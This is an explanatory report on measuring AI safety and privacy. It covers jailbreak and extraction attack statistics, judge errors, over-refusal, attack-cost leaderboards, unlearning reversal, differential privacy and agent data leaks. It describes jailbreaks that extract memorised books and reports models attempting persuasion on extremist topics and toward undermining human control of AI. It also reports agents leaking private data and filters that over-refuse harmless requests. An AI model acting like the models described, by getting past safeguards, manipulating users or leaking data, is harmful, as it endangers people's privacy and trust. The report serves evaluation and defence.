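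Attempts often aren't independent. A tester may write 30 versions of each of ten ideas and count 300 attacks. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten independent trials, and a clean result allows a true rate of up to 26%. When the versions are only partly alike, a standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

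where $m$ is the number of versions per idea and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $m = 30$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 attacks are worth about 77, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%. A clean test provides no way to estimate $\rho$, since every result is the same. It is safer for testers to report how many distinct ideas they tried as well as how many prompts.

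The 39% figure can also be too high or too low. Suppose one attack in 2,000 always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks one at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 0.05% chance of success. But once anyone finds the working attack and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed. An adaptive attacker also learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to work than earlier ones.

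### When the judge is wrong

Judge errors affect the measured success rate even when the attacks are well chosen. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that the judge catches and $f$ the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is $p$, the judge will on average report

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose a hypothetical judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. If training lowers the true failure rate from 15% to 1%, the reported rate falls from 13.7% to 2.8%, which is an 80% reduction instead of the true 93%. About 70% of the responses flagged after training are false alarms, and even a perfect model would appear to fail 2% of the time.

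Developers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people check a sample of responses, then calculate the true rate from $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$. They need a new sample after each round, because training changes the responses and may change the judge's errors. In MART, for instance, scores from the safety model used for training improved much more than human ratings did.

Counting a jailbreak as successful if the response opens by agreeing to help, as many researchers have done, is particularly unreliable with newer models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, explains that OpenAI now trains models to answer some dangerous requests in a harmless way. A model asked how to make explosives may agree to help and then list licensed pyrotechnicians. This method would count that response as a successful jailbreak even though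 it contains nothing dangerous.

A stricter definition avoids some of these mistakes. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the response both breaks the safety policy and answers the harmful request. If an attacker asks for someone's address, a rude reply that doesn't give the address would not count as a leak.

Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. In the StruQ experiment, their attacker had found a way to get a high score that didn't measure whether the defence worked. This checking is easiest when there are few successes. Testers also need to read a sample of the responses that passed, to catch missed failures.

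### Pairing harmful and harmless requests

The test for over-refusal should include harmless requests that closely resemble the attacks. An assistant that refuses to reveal another customer's address should still tell customers the address it holds for them. If the test contains only questions about opening hours, a model that has learned to refuse every request mentioning an address will pass.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a paired test on WARD, a filter for web agents. They trained it on their attack pages, then made a harmless version of each page by replacing the pop-up's text with a legitimate notice and removing the malicious link.

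| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the screenshot agent that succeeded | 91.5% | 0% |
| Attacks on the page-code agent that succeeded | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless twins, screenshot agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless twins, page-code agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |

For the page-code agent, the retrained filter handled both pages correctly in at most 23.3% of pairs. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. If only one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, it would raise about 770 false alarms for every attack it stopped. The perfect score was also measured on the kind of page used in its training, and an attacker who adapted to the retrained filter might still get through.

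Ordinary pages can reveal the same problem when it is severe enough. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent 60 times on clean pages and pages with a cookie banner. DeAction had the lowest adaptive success rate for the page-code agent, at 74.1%, but raised false alarms in 43 of those runs.

### Results with and without safeguards

A low attack success rate can mean either that the model couldn't do harm or that it declined to. To find out which, testers can remove the invented company assistant's safety training and ask it for another customer's address. If access controls still block the request, the assistant's refusals are only a backup. If it gives out the address, the customer's privacy depends on those refusals.

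*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish test results for two versions of a model, one that doesn't refuse requests (pre-mitigation) and one with safeguards (post-mitigation). A model is safest if it lacks a dangerous ability and also refuses harmful requests. If it lacks the ability but complies, it may be safe to release, though its weak safeguards are a warning for more capable successors. If it has the ability but refuses, the developer has to protect its parameters and test whether attackers can get past the refusals. If it has the ability and complies, it isn't ready for release.

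In March 2025, researchers found that companies rarely reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic had tested a version of Claude that rarely refused but hadn't published matching results for the released one.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the argument with chemistry questions. They had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they estimated ability from multiple-choice questions that the public versions would answer. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right. On more openly dangerous versions of the questions, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 only 10–15% of the time. A test of ability alone would not have shown this difference. But the second test had just 39 questions, so the result for o1 is based on about five answers.

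The comparison is harder to apply to misinformation. Almost any capable model can write a plausible false story, so a pre-mitigation test may show only that the model writes well. Such a test is more informative for memorised personal data because, without refusals, it can show how much of that data the model stores.

Attackers might also get worse answers from a jailbroken model than from one with no safeguards. Gleave cites ETH Zurich research in which jailbreaking reduced accuracy by as much as 92%, but also newer Anthropic work in which recent models lost almost no accuracy. He advises developers not to rely on such a loss for safety.

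### Attack cost

If an attacker always gets through eventually, the success rate stays at 100% even when a round has made the attack much harder. Measuring the time or money an attack takes can reveal that improvement. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, although testers still broke every system. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so a figure for one kind of harm can greatly overstate the protection against another.

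FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard ranks models by the estimated amount an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. To search for these jailbreaks, FAR.AI automatically combined known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its estimates assume that the attacker uses the same tools.

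The group estimated the cost of an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58 for one that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked only in the cyber domain. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300 to break. The group found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

How much protection a low success rate provides also depends on the cost of an attack. If each independent attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of the first success is $c/p$. For example, if an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 0.05% of the time, the expected cost is $20. That may deter someone who wants a single fake article, but not someone who can sell stolen records for thousands of dollars. A universal jailbreak costs even less per use because the attacker pays to find it only once.

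FAR.AI warns that its estimates are a lower bound and don't guarantee safety. They assume an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The estimates cover chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats, so a high price in those domains isn't evidence that a model protects personal data or resists requests for misinformation.

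### Testing every release

A result applies to the version tested, and the next release can be worse. FAR.AI found an example of this with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval. *It’s the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the test, which counts a model's attempts to change someone's beliefs or intentions, whether or not they succeed. According to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the tested model talks to a simulated user, and a separate model judges whether the tested model's messages contain an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and terrorist recruitment.

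Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in February 2026, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion in 35% of cases on clearly harmful topics, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in almost all of them, without any jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved on their predecessors, attempting it in fewer than 10% of cases. Even so, they refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories, a common form of misinformation, or to undermine human control of AI, up from about zero.

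The result for Gemini 3 Pro also depended on its reasoning effort and instructions. It attempted persuasion about 90% of the time at low effort and about 25% at high effort. Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one that described the exercise as research, gave a rate of 75%. A developer could therefore mistake a change in either setting for an improvement in the model. Kowal and colleagues also tested successive releases of Gemini Pro, including minor versions, over about a year and found that the rate rose and fell sharply, with no steady improvement.

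Google's tests also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than earlier models to try to manipulate people. The company reported no evidence that the model was better at it. However, the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5, and the test had too few data points to tell whether that increase was due to chance.

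## Leaks of memorised training data

Developers can train a model to withhold a phone number it has memorised, but the number stays in the model's parameters, and a different attack may extract it. A round of the cycle can therefore lower the attack success rate without removing the memorised data. To remove it, developers have to change either the training data or what the model learns from that data.

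### Why models memorise

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token. Grammar and general knowledge help it predict most prose, but nothing in a person's name helps it predict their phone number, so it can learn to predict the number better only by memorising it.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, adopt a definition from Vitaly Feldman. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set, and $Q(f, x_i)$ a measure of how well model $f$ predicts record $x_i$. The model's memorisation of that record is

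$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim A(S)}\big[Q(f,x_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{f\sim A(S\setminus i)}\big[Q(f,x_i)\big].$$

The first term is the average over models trained with the record, and the second is the average over models trained without it. If the first group gives someone's phone number a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it almost none, the first group has memorised it. Knowing the capital of France doesn't count as memorisation in this sense, because a model would learn that without any particular page.

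Feldman also argued that some memorisation is necessary for accuracy. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, and a model that doesn't learn them will do badly on similar cases later. During training, a useful rare example looks the same as a useless one, such as a mislabelled picture. A model that learns from rare examples will therefore tend to memorise some useless ones too, and in text these can include private details.

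This definition misses an important kind of memorisation, that of repeated text, which is especially easy to extract. If a passage appears on 1,000 pages, removing one page changes almost nothing, so the score for that page is close to zero. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that earlier research had found that duplication strongly increases memorisation.

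### What counts as extraction

In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it writes the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, long enough that a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models*.

In this test the attacker already has half of the passage, so it is a better measure of what the model has stored than of what a stranger could extract. Borkar and colleagues mostly used a test closer to a stranger's position, in which they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its output for email addresses from the training data.

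The researchers needed the training data to check the results, because an email address is short and a model can invent a plausible one. Outsiders testing a commercial model rarely have that data. They can make a much stronger case for memorisation with long passages, which is one reason researchers study books.

### Guessing who was in the data

Membership inference requires much less of the model, because the attacker already has the record. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, used an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and measures how confident each is about it. They fit a bell curve to each group's scores, then compare how well the two curves explain the target model's score, $s$:

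$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in the training set})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in the training set})}.$$

A ratio above 1 suggests that the record was in the training set. An attacker who wants few false positives can require a much higher ratio.

The attack's average accuracy can hide serious exposure for some members. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small labelled training pictures, LiRA identified 1.5% of members while wrongly flagging 0.01% of non-members. At those rates, among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it would correctly identify 150 members and wrongly flag one non-member. Most members would go undetected, but those 150 would have almost no protection.

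Borkar and colleagues chose to study extraction partly because membership inference often fails on large language models. But a better attack or a change to the training set can still expose a record after one attack has failed.

### From GPT-2 to production models

The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted 600 memorised examples from GPT-2 in a study published in 2021. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, so the team had no refusals to overcome.

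In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr attacked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already aligned, or trained to follow instructions and decline some requests. Simple, repetitive prompts still made it write out training text that the prompts did not contain. Alignment had changed how the model answered ordinary requests but had left the text in its parameters. Ahmed and colleagues note that Nasr's team counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used for training.

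*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports an experiment with a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, that suggests the same thing. Given a plot summary, the aligned model wrote a passage that followed the plot in new words. After fine-tuning, it answered the same kind of request with long verbatim excerpts from published books.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked for the rest, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Two models refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak that retries a request with random changes. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

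| Model | Share of book recovered | Jailbreak attempts | Cost after the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

As a check, they tried the attack on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. It failed on every model, as expected.

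These figures come from the best single run for each model, with settings that differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model had heavily memorised, and even then most runs recovered no more than 10% of the text. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may or may not have memorised more of the book.

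The researchers told the companies about the procedure in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, it still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, which these results don't cover.

The results are also weak evidence of how often models leak private details, because a famous novel can appear many times in training data, whereas a private person's address may appear once. The results do show that refusals and filters can fail to protect text that a model has stored.

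### What each defence removes

| Defence | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Output filters and trained refusals | Some responses that contain the text | The text in the model's parameters |
| Deduplication | Extra copies in the training data | One copy, and similar text |
| Unlearning | The model's ability to reproduce chosen text | Enough for brief training to restore it |
| Differential privacy | Most of the influence of any one record | Information repeated across many records |

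Of the four defences, filters and refusals are the easiest to add to a finished model, and they are the only ones that do not change the stored text at all. Ahmed and colleagues got past output filters by changing a setting for each model.

Deduplication reduces the repetition that makes text easy to extract, but some text that appears only once can still be extracted. Borkar and colleagues inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it for three passes. They extracted 283 addresses from the model trained on the full set. Small fine-tuning sets like this are probably riskier than the enormous collections used to pretrain models, from which researchers have rarely extracted text that appears only once.

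Similar text can also expose an address that has no exact duplicate. In another experiment, some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. They found 177 such cases. When they removed all later training text containing the names in those addresses, all but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking. A search for exact duplicates would have missed that text.

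Deduplication can appear to make privacy worse. When Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, membership inference became more accurate on some of the remaining pictures. Before the duplicates were removed, a model could learn a picture from one copy, which made it hard to tell whether another copy was also in the training set. But someone whose photo is in the data cares whether any copy is there. If all the copies are included or excluded together, duplicates make membership easier to detect.

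### Unlearning and its reversal

The most reliable form of unlearning is to delete a record from the training data and retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive, so most methods adjust the trained model instead. Researchers test these methods with relearning attacks, which briefly fine-tune the model and check whether the removed material comes back.

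Knowledge removed from a model by unlearning usually returns with further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several unlearning methods, including a new one called K-FADE, on hazardous biology. After 200 training steps of eight examples each, nearly all of the removed knowledge had returned. For the older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia training better, but it did not resist training on related documents.

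*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after unlearning with RMU and 30 points after Adaptive-RMU, both common methods. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had already severely damaged their general abilities. A developer who ran only the relearning test could wrongly conclude that these models were secure.

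Removing the facts in TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, is closer to deleting personal information on request. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly recovered the facts when trained on the deleted data. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but not as much as training without the data from the start. In *BLADE* (2026), one pass of training on the deleted data also weakened the two methods tested, including the paper's own.

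These TOFU results are weaker evidence than they look, because training on deleted facts can teach them to any model, including one that never knew them. A better test is whether the unlearned model recovers the facts faster than a model that never saw the data learns them. The Wikipedia result is harder to attribute to new learning, since general articles are unlikely to teach a model much hazardous biology. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which small or only loosely related datasets reversed unlearning.

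*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes an explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns with further training. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Most unlearning methods mainly change the directions with the most variation, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes in the directions with little variation last longer, and a method that targets them reduced how much knowledge returned. Most of these experiments tested answers to questions about hazardous subjects or invented people, so they don't show whether an exact phone number would return as easily.

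Later rounds of defensive fine-tuning can also undo unlearning, as ordinary fine-tuning did in *Safin-1.5*. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests reapplying the unlearning update after each run, which it reports takes little compute. This works only while the developer controls the model's parameters, because once they are public, anyone can fine-tune the model without reapplying the update.

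### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record in the first place. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small extra probability $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the probability can rise to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus $\delta$.

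Differential privacy also limits every membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. The share of members an attacker identifies can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% and $\varepsilon = 2$, the limit is about 0.074%, or seven members in 10,000. LiRA identified 150 in 10,000 on the unprotected image models.

The usual training method is called DP-SGD. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for example $i$, the change to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on it. At each step, DP-SGD uses

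$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. The procedure first shrinks any gradient longer than $C$, so no example can have an outsized effect, then adds random noise to hide what remains. A larger batch spreads the same noise over more examples, so private training favours very large batches.

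The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a passage appears in $k$ records, the limit on its combined influence weakens from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and $\delta$ grows too. At $\varepsilon = 2$, five copies raise the factor from 7.4 to about 22,000, which is too loose to guarantee much privacy.

### What VaultGemma achieved and cost

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It has one billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, reports a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same data as Gemma 2, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

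The developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and tested whether it reproduced another 50 hidden tokens. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee does not cover all copies of a repeated sequence together, and some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) therefore tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With five tries per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

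These results are compatible with Google's, because a random sample contains few heavily repeated passages. Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect VaultGemma's training data, but the model produced text it could hardly have guessed, such as the second half of a random-looking code. Two of another 200 prompts produced details of real people, but it is unclear whether these details came from the training data.

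Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced VaultGemma for Google, explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a private fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many. This is useful for general knowledge, but it is a privacy risk when the repeated fact is a home address copied across dozens of websites.

The privacy protection made VaultGemma much less capable. Sinha and McKenna compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The first three rows below are benchmark scores from Google's technical report. The last two are from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had each model write encyclopedia articles and measured the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

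| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Supported claims, AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The science result is striking because VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles, which date from after GPT-2's release. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of differential privacy, because Gemma 3 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained differently, and Gemma 2, which also beat VaultGemma, was trained on the same data but is twice as large.

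Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on articles about recent AI products. The share of supported claims fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The drop to 33.8% could be due to chance, and the automated scorer often disagreed with people. Still, when people checked a sample of the better articles, the supported share was 54% for the ordinary model and 32% for the private one.

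When the private models failed to learn a fact, they tended to write something false instead of saying they didn't know or leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues think this happens because the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Training a model to admit ignorance, as Microsoft did with Phi-4, might recover some of the loss, but they did not test this.

A small experiment with GPT-2 and made-up facts measured how many repetitions a private model needed to learn a fact. At $\varepsilon = 30$, the pretrained model learned a fact only if the fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none of the facts even at that frequency. VaultGemma evidently learned many facts at $\varepsilon = 2$ from a far larger dataset, so these thresholds don't apply to every model. But a developer who measured only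 memorisation would count private training as a success and miss the increase in false claims.

### The privacy onion effect

Deleting only the most exposed records would seem a cheaper alternative. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues tested this on pictures:

1. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used LiRA to measure how exposed each of the 50,000 pictures was.
2. They removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, which were mostly unusual or mislabelled.
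3. They trained new models on the remaining 45,000 and attacked those pictures again.

Before the removal of 5,000 pictures from the training set, LiRA identified 1.5% of all members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 pictures that would remain. If each picture's exposure were fixed, LiRA should still have identified 0.1% of those pictures after the removal. It identified 0.6%, about six times as many as expected, because pictures that had been safe were now exposed.

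The researchers call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records reveals another. They ruled out measurement noise as the cause, because exposure scores were almost identical in two independent sets of 100,000 models. They also ruled out the smaller dataset, because removing 5,000 random pictures barely changed exposure. The effect persisted after they removed duplicates.

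Deleting pictures might also have freed space in the model to memorise others. To test this, the researchers replaced the deleted pictures with 5,000 strange ones from another dataset, with random labels. The remaining CIFAR-10 pictures stayed just as exposed, which suggests that freed space was not the cause.

The effect depended on which pictures were removed. Suppose a dataset contains two unusual photographs of similar birds. The model learns about that kind of bird from both, so neither has much influence alone. If the more unusual one is removed, the other no longer has a similar example beside it, and the model has to memorise it. Carlini and colleagues found this pattern in the ten pictures whose exposure rose most. Removing all 5,000 raised LiRA's accuracy on these ten from 71% to 90%, where 50% is chance. Removing 25 influential pictures for each of the ten produced more than half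 of that increase. For ten pictures chosen at random, removing 25 raised accuracy only from 67% to 71%.

They also removed the pictures 100 at a time over 50 rounds, measuring exposure again after each round, which is very close to a find-and-delete cycle. The result was almost the same as deleting all 5,000 at once, so repeating the search did not solve the problem.

### Finding and deleting in a language model

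Borkar and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 XL by repeatedly extracting email addresses, deleting them from the fine-tuning data and fine-tuning the original model again. The first deletion stopped the known leaks, but the model then leaked addresses it had not leaked before. The researchers deleted those too, and by the fourth update the same 25,000 prompts extracted no addresses.

To check whether chance variation in training alone could explain these leaks, the researchers fine-tuned five more models on the unchanged data. The models trained after deletions leaked more new addresses in every comparison. The newly exposed addresses had been unusually easy for the original model to predict, so they were probably already close to leaking.

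This shows the onion effect in a language model, though only in fine-tuning with email addresses. Borkar and colleagues did not test pretraining, or methods that adjust a finished model instead of retraining it. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, unlike random deletion in the picture experiment. Some of the effect in language models may therefore come from any change to the data, not only from removing the most exposed records.

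The cycle succeeded by its own test, since the leaks eventually stopped. But that test used the same prompts each time and always took the model's most likely next token. Different prompts or more varied sampling might have found more leaks, just as held-out attacks often succeed after the original ones fail. The people whose addresses appeared in the second round also had no warning, because an earlier test had found them safe.

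Adding data can have a similar effect. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the fine-tuning set, they could extract 283 addresses, up from 57, and some of the new leaks came from the original half. Developers therefore need to retest all the personal data after any change to the training set, with new prompts as well as old ones. Carlini and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone could request deletions chosen to expose a particular person, but they did not try this on a language model.

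If the invented company fine-tuned its assistant on old support conversations, it could find and delete leaking records one round at a time, but each deletion might expose another customer. It would do better to remove addresses and account numbers before training, since the assistant can look them up when it needs them. For the conversations that remain, Sinha and McKenna recommend applying differential privacy to each user instead of each sequence wherever developers can tell which user the data came from. If a customer had called 20 times, the guarantee would then cover all 20 calls together as one record.

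## Leaks of information a model is given or can infer

An assistant that can look up an address doesn't need to memorise it, but it can still give the address to the wrong person. A company can't prevent this by withholding its records, because the assistant needs them to do its job. The assistant should give a customer's delivery address to the courier, but not to a stranger who calls about the parcel.

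Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains the difference. It holds that whether sharing information is proper depends on the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who may expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see their medical details. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five features that matter: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence or with consent.

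In the parcel example, only the recipient changes. A filter that searches outgoing messages for addresses checks only the type of information, so it would also block the message to the courier. The judge in the cycle therefore needs information about who is asking, whose address it is and the terms on which the company holds it.

### What the tests measure

ConfAIde (2023) presents a model with invented situations and, according to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), tests whether it can judge which disclosures are appropriate. PrivacyLens (2024) also has the model act, for example by writing an email, and checks whether the result contains private information. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that PrivacyLens exposed a gap between the norms models state and what they do when carrying out a user's instructions.

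AgentDAM (2025) has agents complete tasks on realistic websites. It supplies sensitive data in the task and, according to *PrivacyFlow*, counts any use of that data as a leak, whoever receives it. This can show whether an agent uses more data than it needs, but not whether the data went to an appropriate recipient.

For each of 936 tasks, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the facts the agent must protect, the people who must not receive them, and enough public facts to complete the task. A language model checks each list against the text of a privacy law. It also plays three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and a fact stays on the protected list only if all three object to its disclosure. The instructions never call for protected facts, but they encourage oversharing, for instance by requiring a briefing that a reader can follow without other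 documents. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager details from a background check.

The table shows six of the 12 combinations tested. The framework is the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Model and framework | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% | 97.1% |
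| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The researchers kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked, so these rates don't show how often the agents leak in ordinary use. That choice may also raise GPT-6 Astra's rate, if it shares weaknesses with its predecessor. The differences between frameworks are easier to interpret because the model and tasks stay the same. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a developer who tests a model in one framework can't assume that the result holds in another.

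Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked information at least once in five runs on 46.0% of tasks. If every task had the same independent 32.5% chance of a leak in each run, the figure would be about 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. This makes them fairly predictable, and developers can reproduce such failures and train on them.

On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers they should have protected, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They seem to have learned more about which types of information look secret than about who should receive what.

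Other tests suggest that doing a task well and handling data well are separate skills. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, improper disclosure rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and leakage tended to rise as agents passed on more of the information a task needed. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart jointly tested three agents (Singapore AISI, 2026). None handled every scenario correctly and safely, and agents that completed a task often read records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people.

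### Searching for attacks and a general defence

In most of these tests, agents leak without anyone trying to deceive them. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) adds an attacker and runs the whole attack-defence-evaluation cycle twice. Its simulations have three agents. The data subject gives private information to the data sender, and the data recipient tries to extract it from the sender. In one scenario, a client has told his lawyer what crimes he is accused of, and the lawyer's pen pal tries to get this information from the lawyer by email.

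The agents use mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. A leak counts only if the sender sends or posts a private item. The language model that checks for leaks agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 sampled actions. Checking is unusually easy here because the data subject says nothing more after sharing the information and never consents to any disclosure, so every disclosure to the recipient is improper.

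Each round has two searches:

1. In the attack search, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 30 versions of the recipient's instructions for one scenario. The researchers run each version once, then run the best one ten more times for a more reliable score. Gemini studies the most successful runs and rewrites the instructions. Each of the 30 lines of search normally learns from its own runs, but when one sets a new record, all of them see the best runs. The search lasts ten steps, and the researchers repeat it for each of five scenarios.
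2. In the defence search, Gemini studies the worst leaks from all five scenarios and rewrites the sender's instructions. The sender gets the same instructions in every scenario. Each step takes 30 simulations, and the search keeps the version with the least leakage.

An attack search takes up to 400 simulations for each scenario, while the defence search takes at most 300 in total. Zhang and Yang put more effort into attacks because effective ones are rare and depend on the situation, whereas a defence has to work in every situation.

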